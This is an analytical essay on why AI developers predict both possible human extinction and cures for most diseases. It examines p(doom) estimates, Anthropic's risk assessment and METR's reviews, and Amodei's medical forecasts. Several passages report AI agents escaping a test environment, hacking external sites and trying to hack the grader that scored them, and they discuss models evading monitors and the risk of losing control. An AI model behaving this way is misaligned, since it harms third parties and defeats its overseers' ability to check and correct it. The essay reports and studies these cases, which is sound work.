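# Why AI developers predict both possible human extinction and cures for disease

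## The two claims and the people who make them

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the people who work on those models. Some of these people say AI could kill every human being. Some, including a few of the same people, say it could cure most diseases. Both predictions are often about the next ten years or so. In September 2026 the two predictions made the news about two weeks apart, and both came from Anthropic.

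On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text before developers refine its behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted him as saying that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and it would be self-improving if it did the research to create its own successors. Coxon also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc noted that Coxon considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it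 is under, though he did not call it fake, and that he said researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

On its own, this was thin evidence about Anthropic. Coxon joined in July 2026, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), which cites the Daily Caller, and his job was not in safety. His colleagues' replies are stronger evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post about the end of the decade, according to the time stamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He said Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.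 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, at more than 10%.

Other staff then expressed differing degrees of alarm. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers there and elsewhere believe their work could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He said he did not know his own probability for literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path and stay on it. According to paddo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and on 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

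These replies came from people who chose to answer a viral post, so they cannot show how common the belief is. They do show that senior people hold it and will put their names to it. Many outsiders think they are wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Others suspected it was marketing, which Coxon had denied in advance.

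Amodei made the hopeful prediction on 23 September, while sharing news that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. He predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. According to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), the prediction depended on researchers being able to use AI at every stage of biomedical research and development. Amodei had already made the prediction earlier that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which opens with cures for "most major diseases" and with his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The next paragraph is about the risks, and the first one he lists is losing control of AI systems.

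### The puzzle

The extinction figure was Hubinger's and the cure prediction was Amodei's, and two colleagues may just disagree. Amodei comes closest to holding both views, but the number he gave in 2025, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which doesn't specify how badly. The puzzle arises if one person thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about a decade, also thinks that AI could cure most diseases in about the same period, and works on building it.

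Three questions are tangled up here.

- **Are the two beliefs consistent?** This is a matter of logic and probability. It has nothing to do with whether either belief is true, or whether the person holding them behaves well.
- **Does the hope of cures justify the risk?** This is an ethical question, and part of it is who has the right to decide. Coxon called the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program), as Hajdari, in *'A gamble with our lives'*, reported.
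- **Why do people who believe in the danger keep building?** This is about motives and circumstances, and cures may play only a small part in the answer. Coxon's own explanation was that Anthropic's staff expect less careful developers to take their place if they slow down.

A surgeon may consistently believe that an operation could kill a patient and that it could cure them. Whether to operate is a separate question, which depends on the odds, the alternatives and what the patient wants. The surgeon's motive is a third question. It might be the hope of a cure, the fee, or the belief that a less skilled colleague would otherwise operate. The operation could therefore be reckless even if the surgeon's beliefs are consistent and the surgeon is honest about the danger.

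The comparison fails in one ethically important way, because a patient can refuse treatment, while nearly everyone whom a frontier developer might kill or cure has had no say.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Coxon told CNN, as Zeteo reported, that he worries about the use of AI to "make itself more intelligent", rather than about today's models. Developers call this recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Amodei wrote in September that the process is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it has made AI advance drastically faster since roughly the summer. He thinks that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results if left unchecked.

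Companies use different terms. Amodei usually says "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own in many copies. In a March 2025 policy filing, he told the White House to expect it as early as late 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, prefers "superintelligence" and has put it "a few thousand days" away, which Hajdari took to mean about 2032.

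The hope of cures and the fear of extinction rest on the same ability. A system that could do the work of many first-rate biologists without supervision might greatly shorten the search for treatments, but the same competence would make it hard to stop if its aims were wrong. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he trained as a biologist, joined AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, and soon concluded that a technology with the power of thought could do great good and great harm, "much like the human mind itself".

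Whether AI does harm depends partly on alignment, and an incident in July 2026 is a small example of what goes wrong without it. OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code. Amodei says they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to the task, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

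Incidents like these are evidence that developers cannot yet reliably make capable systems do only what they intend, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. Predicting extinction from a break-in at a code-sharing platform requires assuming that future systems will be far more capable, that alignment will not improve to match, and that people will fail to contain the result. Amodei considers a version of the first two assumptions a serious possibility. He argues that a group of agents no better aligned than these, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage.

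### Extinction and lesser disasters

"Catastrophic" can describe very different levels of harm. Amodei worries that within the next six to twelve months, such a group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Humanity would recover from that disaster. A terrorist who used AI to design a biological weapon might kill a very large number of people and still leave most of the world alive.

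Extinction means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good, for instance because AI systems hold all the real power and nobody can take it back. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, distinguished the two in a comment that Axios quoted. He wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of ...", and if that happens "then most people could die". He expects the loss of control but describes the deaths only as possible, and he says "most people" rather than everyone.

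Few speakers are so careful. The informal term p(doom), or probability of doom, may refer to extinction, disempowerment or, more loosely, things going terribly, and people who quote each other's figures often do not say which they mean. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked what outcomes *are* similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is the usual candidate, but people disagree about how bad it would be, since a disempowered humanity might live in misery or in some comfort.

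The distinction also matters for the promise of cures, because only extinction would leave no one to receive them. Medical research could resume after a botnet or even an engineered plague. Under permanent disempowerment, people might still receive excellent medicine, though they would no longer be in charge of it.

### Credences

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 (certain that something will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a credence above 0.1.

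Axios compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. The comparison explains why the public was so shaken, but the risk of machines in service can be estimated from records, such as an airline's count of flights and crashes, and nobody has such a record for superintelligences. Hubinger's figure is therefore a judgement, and another well-informed person could look at the same evidence and settle on 1% or 50%. Axios also pointed out that inside the companies, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The number still has meaning, because someone who really believes there is a 10% chance of disaster should treat it as a serious danger while expecting, on balance, that it will not happen.

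People who state probabilities for AI outcomes can also affect those outcomes. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and those who govern it. A stated chance of extinction therefore often includes assumptions about how people will act, which the speaker may not state.

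Nearly every version of both claims uses the word "could", which doesn't specify a probability. Someone who says that AI could kill everyone, or that it could cure most diseases, may think the probability is 0.5 or 0.001. Hubinger was unusual in giving a figure and a time period.

### The 2023 statement

Frontier developers had been warning of extinction for years before Coxon resigned. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" and put the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, counted more than 300 signatories. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, so the leaders of all three companies had signed the statement more than three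 years before Hubinger's post. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI, also signed. Hinton had recently left Google so that he could speak more openly about the dangers.

Signing committed them to very little, because the sentence contains no probability, date or proposal. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technologists and experts, including Elon Musk, had gone further by signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton, who did not sign that letter, thought a pause was unrealistic because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Some experts objected to the May statement because they thought talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as the spread of misinformation.

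In 2023 Hinton thought superintelligence might be only 20 years away, and he gave this as a reason for urgency. By September 2026 he was telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate.

Much of the history of the hopeful claim comes from Amodei. He set out his hopes for biology and medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), then turned to the dangers in a companion essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026). There he explains that the earlier essay was about a civilisation that had already "made it through to adulthood", with the risks behind it, while the later one is about whether humanity will get that far.

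## What a stated chance of extinction means

Hubinger's figure is easier to interpret than most because he named both an event (AI kills all humans) and a period (the next decade). A bare "10%" could refer to anything from a decade of severe job losses to human extinction. To agree or disagree with such a number, a reader needs to know the event, the period, any condition attached to the estimate, and whether it is the speaker's personal impression or a view adjusted to account for people who think differently.

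The term p(doom) specifies none of them, and Axios alone has used it in two ways. In *Behind the Curtain*, it means the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, while in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, it can also cover the collapse of civilisation.

### The event

Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going badly when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, and he gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". The Washington Times (2026) listed loss of human control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse among the consequences that the 25% covered. Nearly everyone would survive mass unemployment, so Amodei's probability of extinction could be far below 25%. His two numbers also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for anything in between. He seems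 to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad, not estimating the chance of any particular disaster.

Christiano has been more precise, giving separate probabilities for separate events. In 2023 he put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. (By powerful AI he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete, which is not quite Amodei's definition.) *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces both estimates. A journalist could fairly report either as Christiano's p(doom), although the second is more than twice the first and neither is a probability of extinction.

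An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, off the top of her head. The question covers more than extinction, because she could die in an AI-assisted attack that most of humanity survived.

### The horizon and the condition

Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, put his p(doom) at 50% over "an undefined time period". Without a time frame, that number is compatible with very different levels of danger. A constant risk of 0.5% a year adds up to 50% after about 140 years, but about 5% over the next ten. Someone who expected that steady risk would give a figure five times as high as Hubinger's, yet be less worried about the coming decade than he is.

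Some estimates cover a period that begins with an event rather than on a particular date. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI". Legg put the chance of this happening within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He was not predicting when such AI would arrive. The question was also ambiguous. It could mean the chance that developers build AI badly and it kills everyone, or the chance that it kills everyone if they build it badly. If Legg was assuming that the AI was badly built, his overall estimate would have been lower than the figures he gave.

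*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* objects in a footnote to single p(doom) numbers because they hide what the speaker assumes about how people will respond to the danger. Someone may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. The paper warns that if listeners mistake a preventable disaster for an unpreventable one, they may give up on stopping it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but said that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it.

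### Personal impressions and adjusted views

In 2024 Hinton said he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50%. He usually gives a lower figure in public, 10–20%, because he takes into account the opinions of people he knows who think the danger is smaller.

The adjustment is reasonable, since other informed people may have noticed something Hinton missed, but it causes problems when estimates are averaged. If ten researchers have each moved towards the views of the other nine, their agreement may look like ten separate judgements when much of it comes from counting the same judgement repeatedly. Hinton's higher figure is what his own reasoning implies, while the lower one is what he thinks a sensible person should believe given all the disagreement.

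The table lists the four details for statements by seven speakers. "Not stated" means that the widely quoted version doesn't include that detail, although the speaker may have given it elsewhere.

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Personal or adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated | Apparently personal ("I personally think") |
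| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, by 2025 | As high as 20% | AI destroys the world | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 onwards | 10–20%; more than 50% | Human extinction; "existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated | Adjusted; personal |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Human-level AI arrives, perhaps badly built | Apparently personal |
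| Paul Christiano, 2026 | None ("I expect") | Permanent loss of control; then most people "could die" | Not stated | Developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment | Apparently personal |
| Jason Wolfe, 2026 | None; says he doesn't know | Literal extinction | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable |

Only Hubinger gave a figure for extinction itself within a fixed number of years from now. Ranking the speakers by their numbers would be a mistake, because Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% may refer to different things.

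### From a conditional estimate to an unconditional one

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. To turn Christiano's 2023 estimate into a plain forecast, someone also has to estimate how likely the assumption is. Let S mean that somebody builds AI that makes human labour obsolete within the next ten years, and let D mean that AI kills most humans. Then:

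P(D) = P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given not S) × P(not S)

Christiano puts P(D given S) at 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that S has a 50% chance of happening, and that if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that weaker AI kills most people, perhaps by helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. P(D) is then 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.105, or about 10%.

That figure is still too high for a forecast about the next decade, because Christiano's ten years begin when somebody builds the AI. If that happens nine years from now, only one of his ten years falls within the coming decade. If the AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the decade, and the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any point in the ten years after that, half of the 20% falls after the decade ends, leaving 10%. The calculation becomes 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.055. The unconditional forecast for the decade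 is therefore 5.5%, based on the same conditional estimate of 20%.

The same calculation works in reverse for Hubinger's estimate. If he thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving this decade, and ignored every other way AI could kill everyone, his "more than 10%" would imply a chance above 20% that superintelligence, once it arrived, would kill everyone before the decade ended. A reader comparing Hubinger's 10% with Christiano's 20% might conclude that Christiano was more worried, when the opposite could easily be true.

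Christiano's 2026 warning of a permanent loss of control applies only if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He could believe this warning and still put the overall chance of losing control quite low if he thought better alignment or a long delay was likely.

Multiplying such steps together is harder when each one is very uncertain. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic foundation Future Fund, gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Bates argued that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by factors of ten or a hundred, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

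Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two steps, and that each step has a probability of either 90% or 1%, with no way to tell which. The four equally likely combinations give overall risks of 81%, 0.9%, 0.9% and 0.01%. Three of the four are under 1%, so the risk is probably tiny. Bates is right that an average, here nearly 21%, can hide this. But a person who has to act without knowing which combination is real should still use the average, because the 81% case, though unlikely, accounts for nearly all the danger.

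### Low risk now and high risk this decade

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, rated the risk of the company's own models doing catastrophic harm through misalignment as "low". In early September, Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%. The two estimates don't contradict each other because they cover different time periods.

The assessment covers the models that Anthropic had by 15 July, including Model 2, which is for internal use only. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through all 186 pages in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the assessment includes the ways misaligned models today could corrupt later ones, but does not try to forecast the risk from later models themselves. Much of Anthropic's argument depends on what its current models can't do. It thinks they are unlikely to be able to plan and act without leaving signs that its monitoring would catch. The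 limitations it lists for the assessment include the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

Anthropic is much less reassuring about a future in which AI does most AI research. It says that if models developed dangerous goals while doing that work, humanity could end up "losing control over civilization entirely". Its staff could not agree on a probability, but they considered effects of that size at least plausible if AI can automate nearly everything people do in research. Anthropic doesn't think its models can do that yet. Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

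A small present risk can therefore belong to the same forecast as a large risk over ten years. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. Over ten years it comes to about 10%, and roughly half of that falls in the final year. Anthropic's "low" and Hubinger's "more than 10%" would both be fair descriptions of that forecast. (The doubling is invented. Real risk might not rise at all, or might jump suddenly.)

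METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought its evidence was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The "low" rating is therefore much less reassuring about future models, because Anthropic is working to make them more capable.

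The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. For its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to non-public data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution.

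Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" rather than "low", though he conceded that nobody has strictly defined either word. He was unimpressed by the argument that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved badly. He pointed out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

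### The case against the numbers

Hinton has given figures himself, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reported. After giving his range of 5–50%, Legg also said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed this worry into a full argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that most estimates of risk come from records of similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, so forecasters have tried substitutes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. None of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

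A good model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can use thousands of observed small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and they can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either that would allow a similar estimate.

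That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record makes a forecaster's judgement trustworthy here, because skill at calling elections is little evidence of skill at predicting something utterly unlike an election. They add that ordinary scoring is very bad at catching people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

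The figure of a trillion forecasts assumes that the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, tens of thousands would probably be enough, though that is still an enormous record for one person. The problem is also less serious for Hubinger's claim than for a claim of 1%, because if someone routinely gave 10% to events with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the error would show after about a hundred forecasts. But even a long record of scored forecasts would lack events similar to extinction.

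Estimates vary as widely as one would expect if people were guessing. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90%. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among specialist forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

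Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. There is also pressure to understate the risk, and no one knows which effect is larger. Coxon said, in the posts that Zeteo collected, that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private.

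### Acting without a reliable number

Anyone deciding what to do about AI relies on some view of the chance of extinction. A company that trains a more capable model is acting as if the risk were small enough to accept, even if nobody there has written down a probability. That assumption is harder to challenge when the company declines to give a number.

A decision may not need a precise number. Suppose a safety measure is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, but not if it is lower. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is a very vague forecast, but anyone who accepted it would know to take the measure, because the whole range is above 1%. A range from 0.01% to 50% would leave the decision open, because part of it is below 1%.

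Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. They object to basing public policy on these forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept. They favour policies that would do good even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. But choosing policies this way rules out every measure that is justified only if the danger is substantial, so in practice it treats the danger as negligible. The objection that a 10% estimate has no sound basis applies equally to an estimate of 0.01%.

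I think Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does show that these figures shouldn't be treated as measurements. The difference between one researcher's 10% and another's 20% means very little, and averaging a hundred guesses doesn't produce a measurement. But Hubinger's figure is still good evidence of what he believes, which is enough to ask whether his beliefs are consistent. The objection also doesn't apply to him and his colleagues as private decision makers.

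The reasons behind an estimate are often easier to test than the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI, but researchers can find out whether models are learning to hide their actions from monitors, or whether an alignment method that works on one model still works on a more capable one. Results on either question ought to change Hubinger's estimate, even though there will never be a record of past extinctions to check it against.

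## What a promise to cure disease means

Predictions of cures leave out even more than extinction estimates do. They rarely come with a probability, and people use similar words for four different kinds of statement. "AI will end cancer by 2036" is a forecast that people can check in 2036. "AI will end cancer within ten years of surpassing the best biologists" is a conditional forecast, and the ten years could begin in 2027, in 2050 or never. "AI could end cancer" states only a possibility, so it could be true even if nobody ever cures cancer. "We are building AI to end cancer" describes an aim, which a company can hold sincerely while expecting to fall short.

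### Who predicted what

Amodei's best-known prediction, made in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, is that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The prediction is conditional. The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He also assumed that "everything goes right", and he called his predictions guesses. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarises them as including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers.

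By August 2026 Amodei was saying that, with AI's help, cures for most human diseases might be five to ten years away, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). He repeated the prediction in September, on the condition that researchers could use AI at every stage, but conceded that the goal sounds hard to achieve, Sina reported.

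He dropped most of the hedging on 10 November, in a video for investors considering buying Anthropic's shares. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expected cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to be "relics of the past" in under ten years. Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in their letter to the same investors, in which they expect AI to speed up medicine profoundly, "potentially curing" a similar list of diseases.

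The November forecast follows from the 2024 essay's prediction only if powerful AI is already here or very close. If it arrives in early 2027, the essay's 5 to 10 years end between 2032 and 2037, which roughly fits the November forecast. If it arrives in 2032, they end between 2037 and 2042, and the November forecast fails even if the essay was right. Someone who gave the essay's conditional prediction a 60% chance, and powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving in time, would give the November forecast about a 30% chance.

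Amodei also promised more in November than in 2024. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that he originally allowed that some rare or difficult cancers might persist, and that he discussed better treatments for heart disease. For Alzheimer's, he stressed prevention because existing damage could be hard to undo. Under his 2024 account, a person who already had advanced Alzheimer's in 2036 would probably still have it.

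Amodei acknowledges that AI hasn't produced the cures yet. In a post on X on 15 August, he wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that "we haven't yet ...". *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. His admission is consistent with the forecast, which is about the future, but his vow is harder to reconcile with the investor video.

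Other chief executives have promised much less. Hassabis says that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help, in a clip that opens the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Hassabis includes every disease, whereas Amodei says "most", but Hassabis gives no date. Altman wrote in September 2025 that "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. By August 2026 the world's AI data centres already had an estimated 30 gigawatts, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. That doesn't refute Altman, mainly because he said "maybe", and partly because many companies share those data centres and use them for many things.

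In August 2026, Altman called it a "terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer while a few others make all the decisions about the future. He was objecting to that bargain and could still expect the cures, although The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) presented his remark as a U-turn from his earlier talk of cures.

| Speaker | Wording | Kind of statement | When the clock starts |
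|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 | Conditional forecast | When powerful AI arrives |
| Amodei, mid-August 2026 | "haven't yet delivered" | Admission about the past | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI could help cure most diseases in 5–10 years | Possibility with a date and a condition | Now |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four diseases "relics of the past" in under a decade | Forecast with a date | Now |
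| Anthropic's co-founders, 2026 | "potentially curing" major diseases | Possibility | No date |
| Hassabis | "one day maybe" all disease | Possibility | No date |
| Altman, September 2025 | "Maybe with 10 gigawatts" | Possibility | No date |
| Altman, on OpenAI's work | Building tools that "one day can help" with problems such as cancer | Aim | No date |

Only the November forecast could turn out plainly false on a known date. Even then, people might argue over whether a disease had become a relic, because a cure reaches patients only after researchers discover it, trials show that it works, and regulators approve it. A laboratory could have a cure for Alzheimer's in 2036 while millions of people still had the disease.

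### Why more intelligence might mean more cures

Amodei's reasoning in the 2024 essay starts from an idea in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. He asks how far extra intelligence would help medicine when other things, such as laboratory animals and good data, remain scarce.

Amodei's answer depends on what he means by AI. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a human biologist does. It would design experiments, run them by controlling laboratory robots or instructing people, and invent new methods of measurement. Many biologists think of AI as a tool for analysing data, which can't do much if the data are bad, but a virtual biologist that lacked the data it needed could start collecting them.

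Amodei then argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them are general tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely. His main example is CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria that scientists turned into a way of editing genes. He thinks that with many more talented and creative researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, and that most other progress in medicine would follow from them. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

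He has several reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of these discoveries. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects are often small and cheap, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of virtual biologists could pursue them at once.

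This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than Amodei makes it sound. It is easy to see in hindsight that CRISPR was there to be found, but much harder to know how many equally useful things could be found now. Scientists who make one great discovery also get better laboratories, more money and the best students, which would help them make a second even if they were no cleverer than their rivals.

Amodei grants that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Biological data are often too noisy for scientists to isolate the effect they are studying. The body's chemistry is so tangled that changing one part of it predictably is hard. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five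 to ten years.

He expects the limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. AI might develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, build better instruments, or choose experiments so well that researchers need fewer of them. Researchers would still have to wait for each result, but thousands of projects could run at the same time.

### The missing data

Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof of principle. This system, built by DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Working out just a few by hand could take a doctoral student years. Amodei points out that AlphaFold did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. The work on AlphaFold won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

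AlphaFold also had advantages that cancer research lacks, according to an article in Transformer on bottlenecks in biology. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of clean, standardised records that biologists had built up over generations. Its output was always a protein's shape, which scientists already had ways to check. Cancer researchers have no equivalent collection, and a cure might be a small molecule, a living cell or something else.

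"Cancer" is a name for more than 200 diseases, which affect different combinations of cells and organs. Before a breast tumour spreads, it releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs to receive its cells. Researchers could know the exact shape of each protein and still not know why it has that effect or how to stop it. They would need to watch the process, which is difficult because a biopsy captures only some of a tumour's cells at a single moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it. Researchers can watch a tumour in a dish for longer, but it is a poor copy of one in a person.

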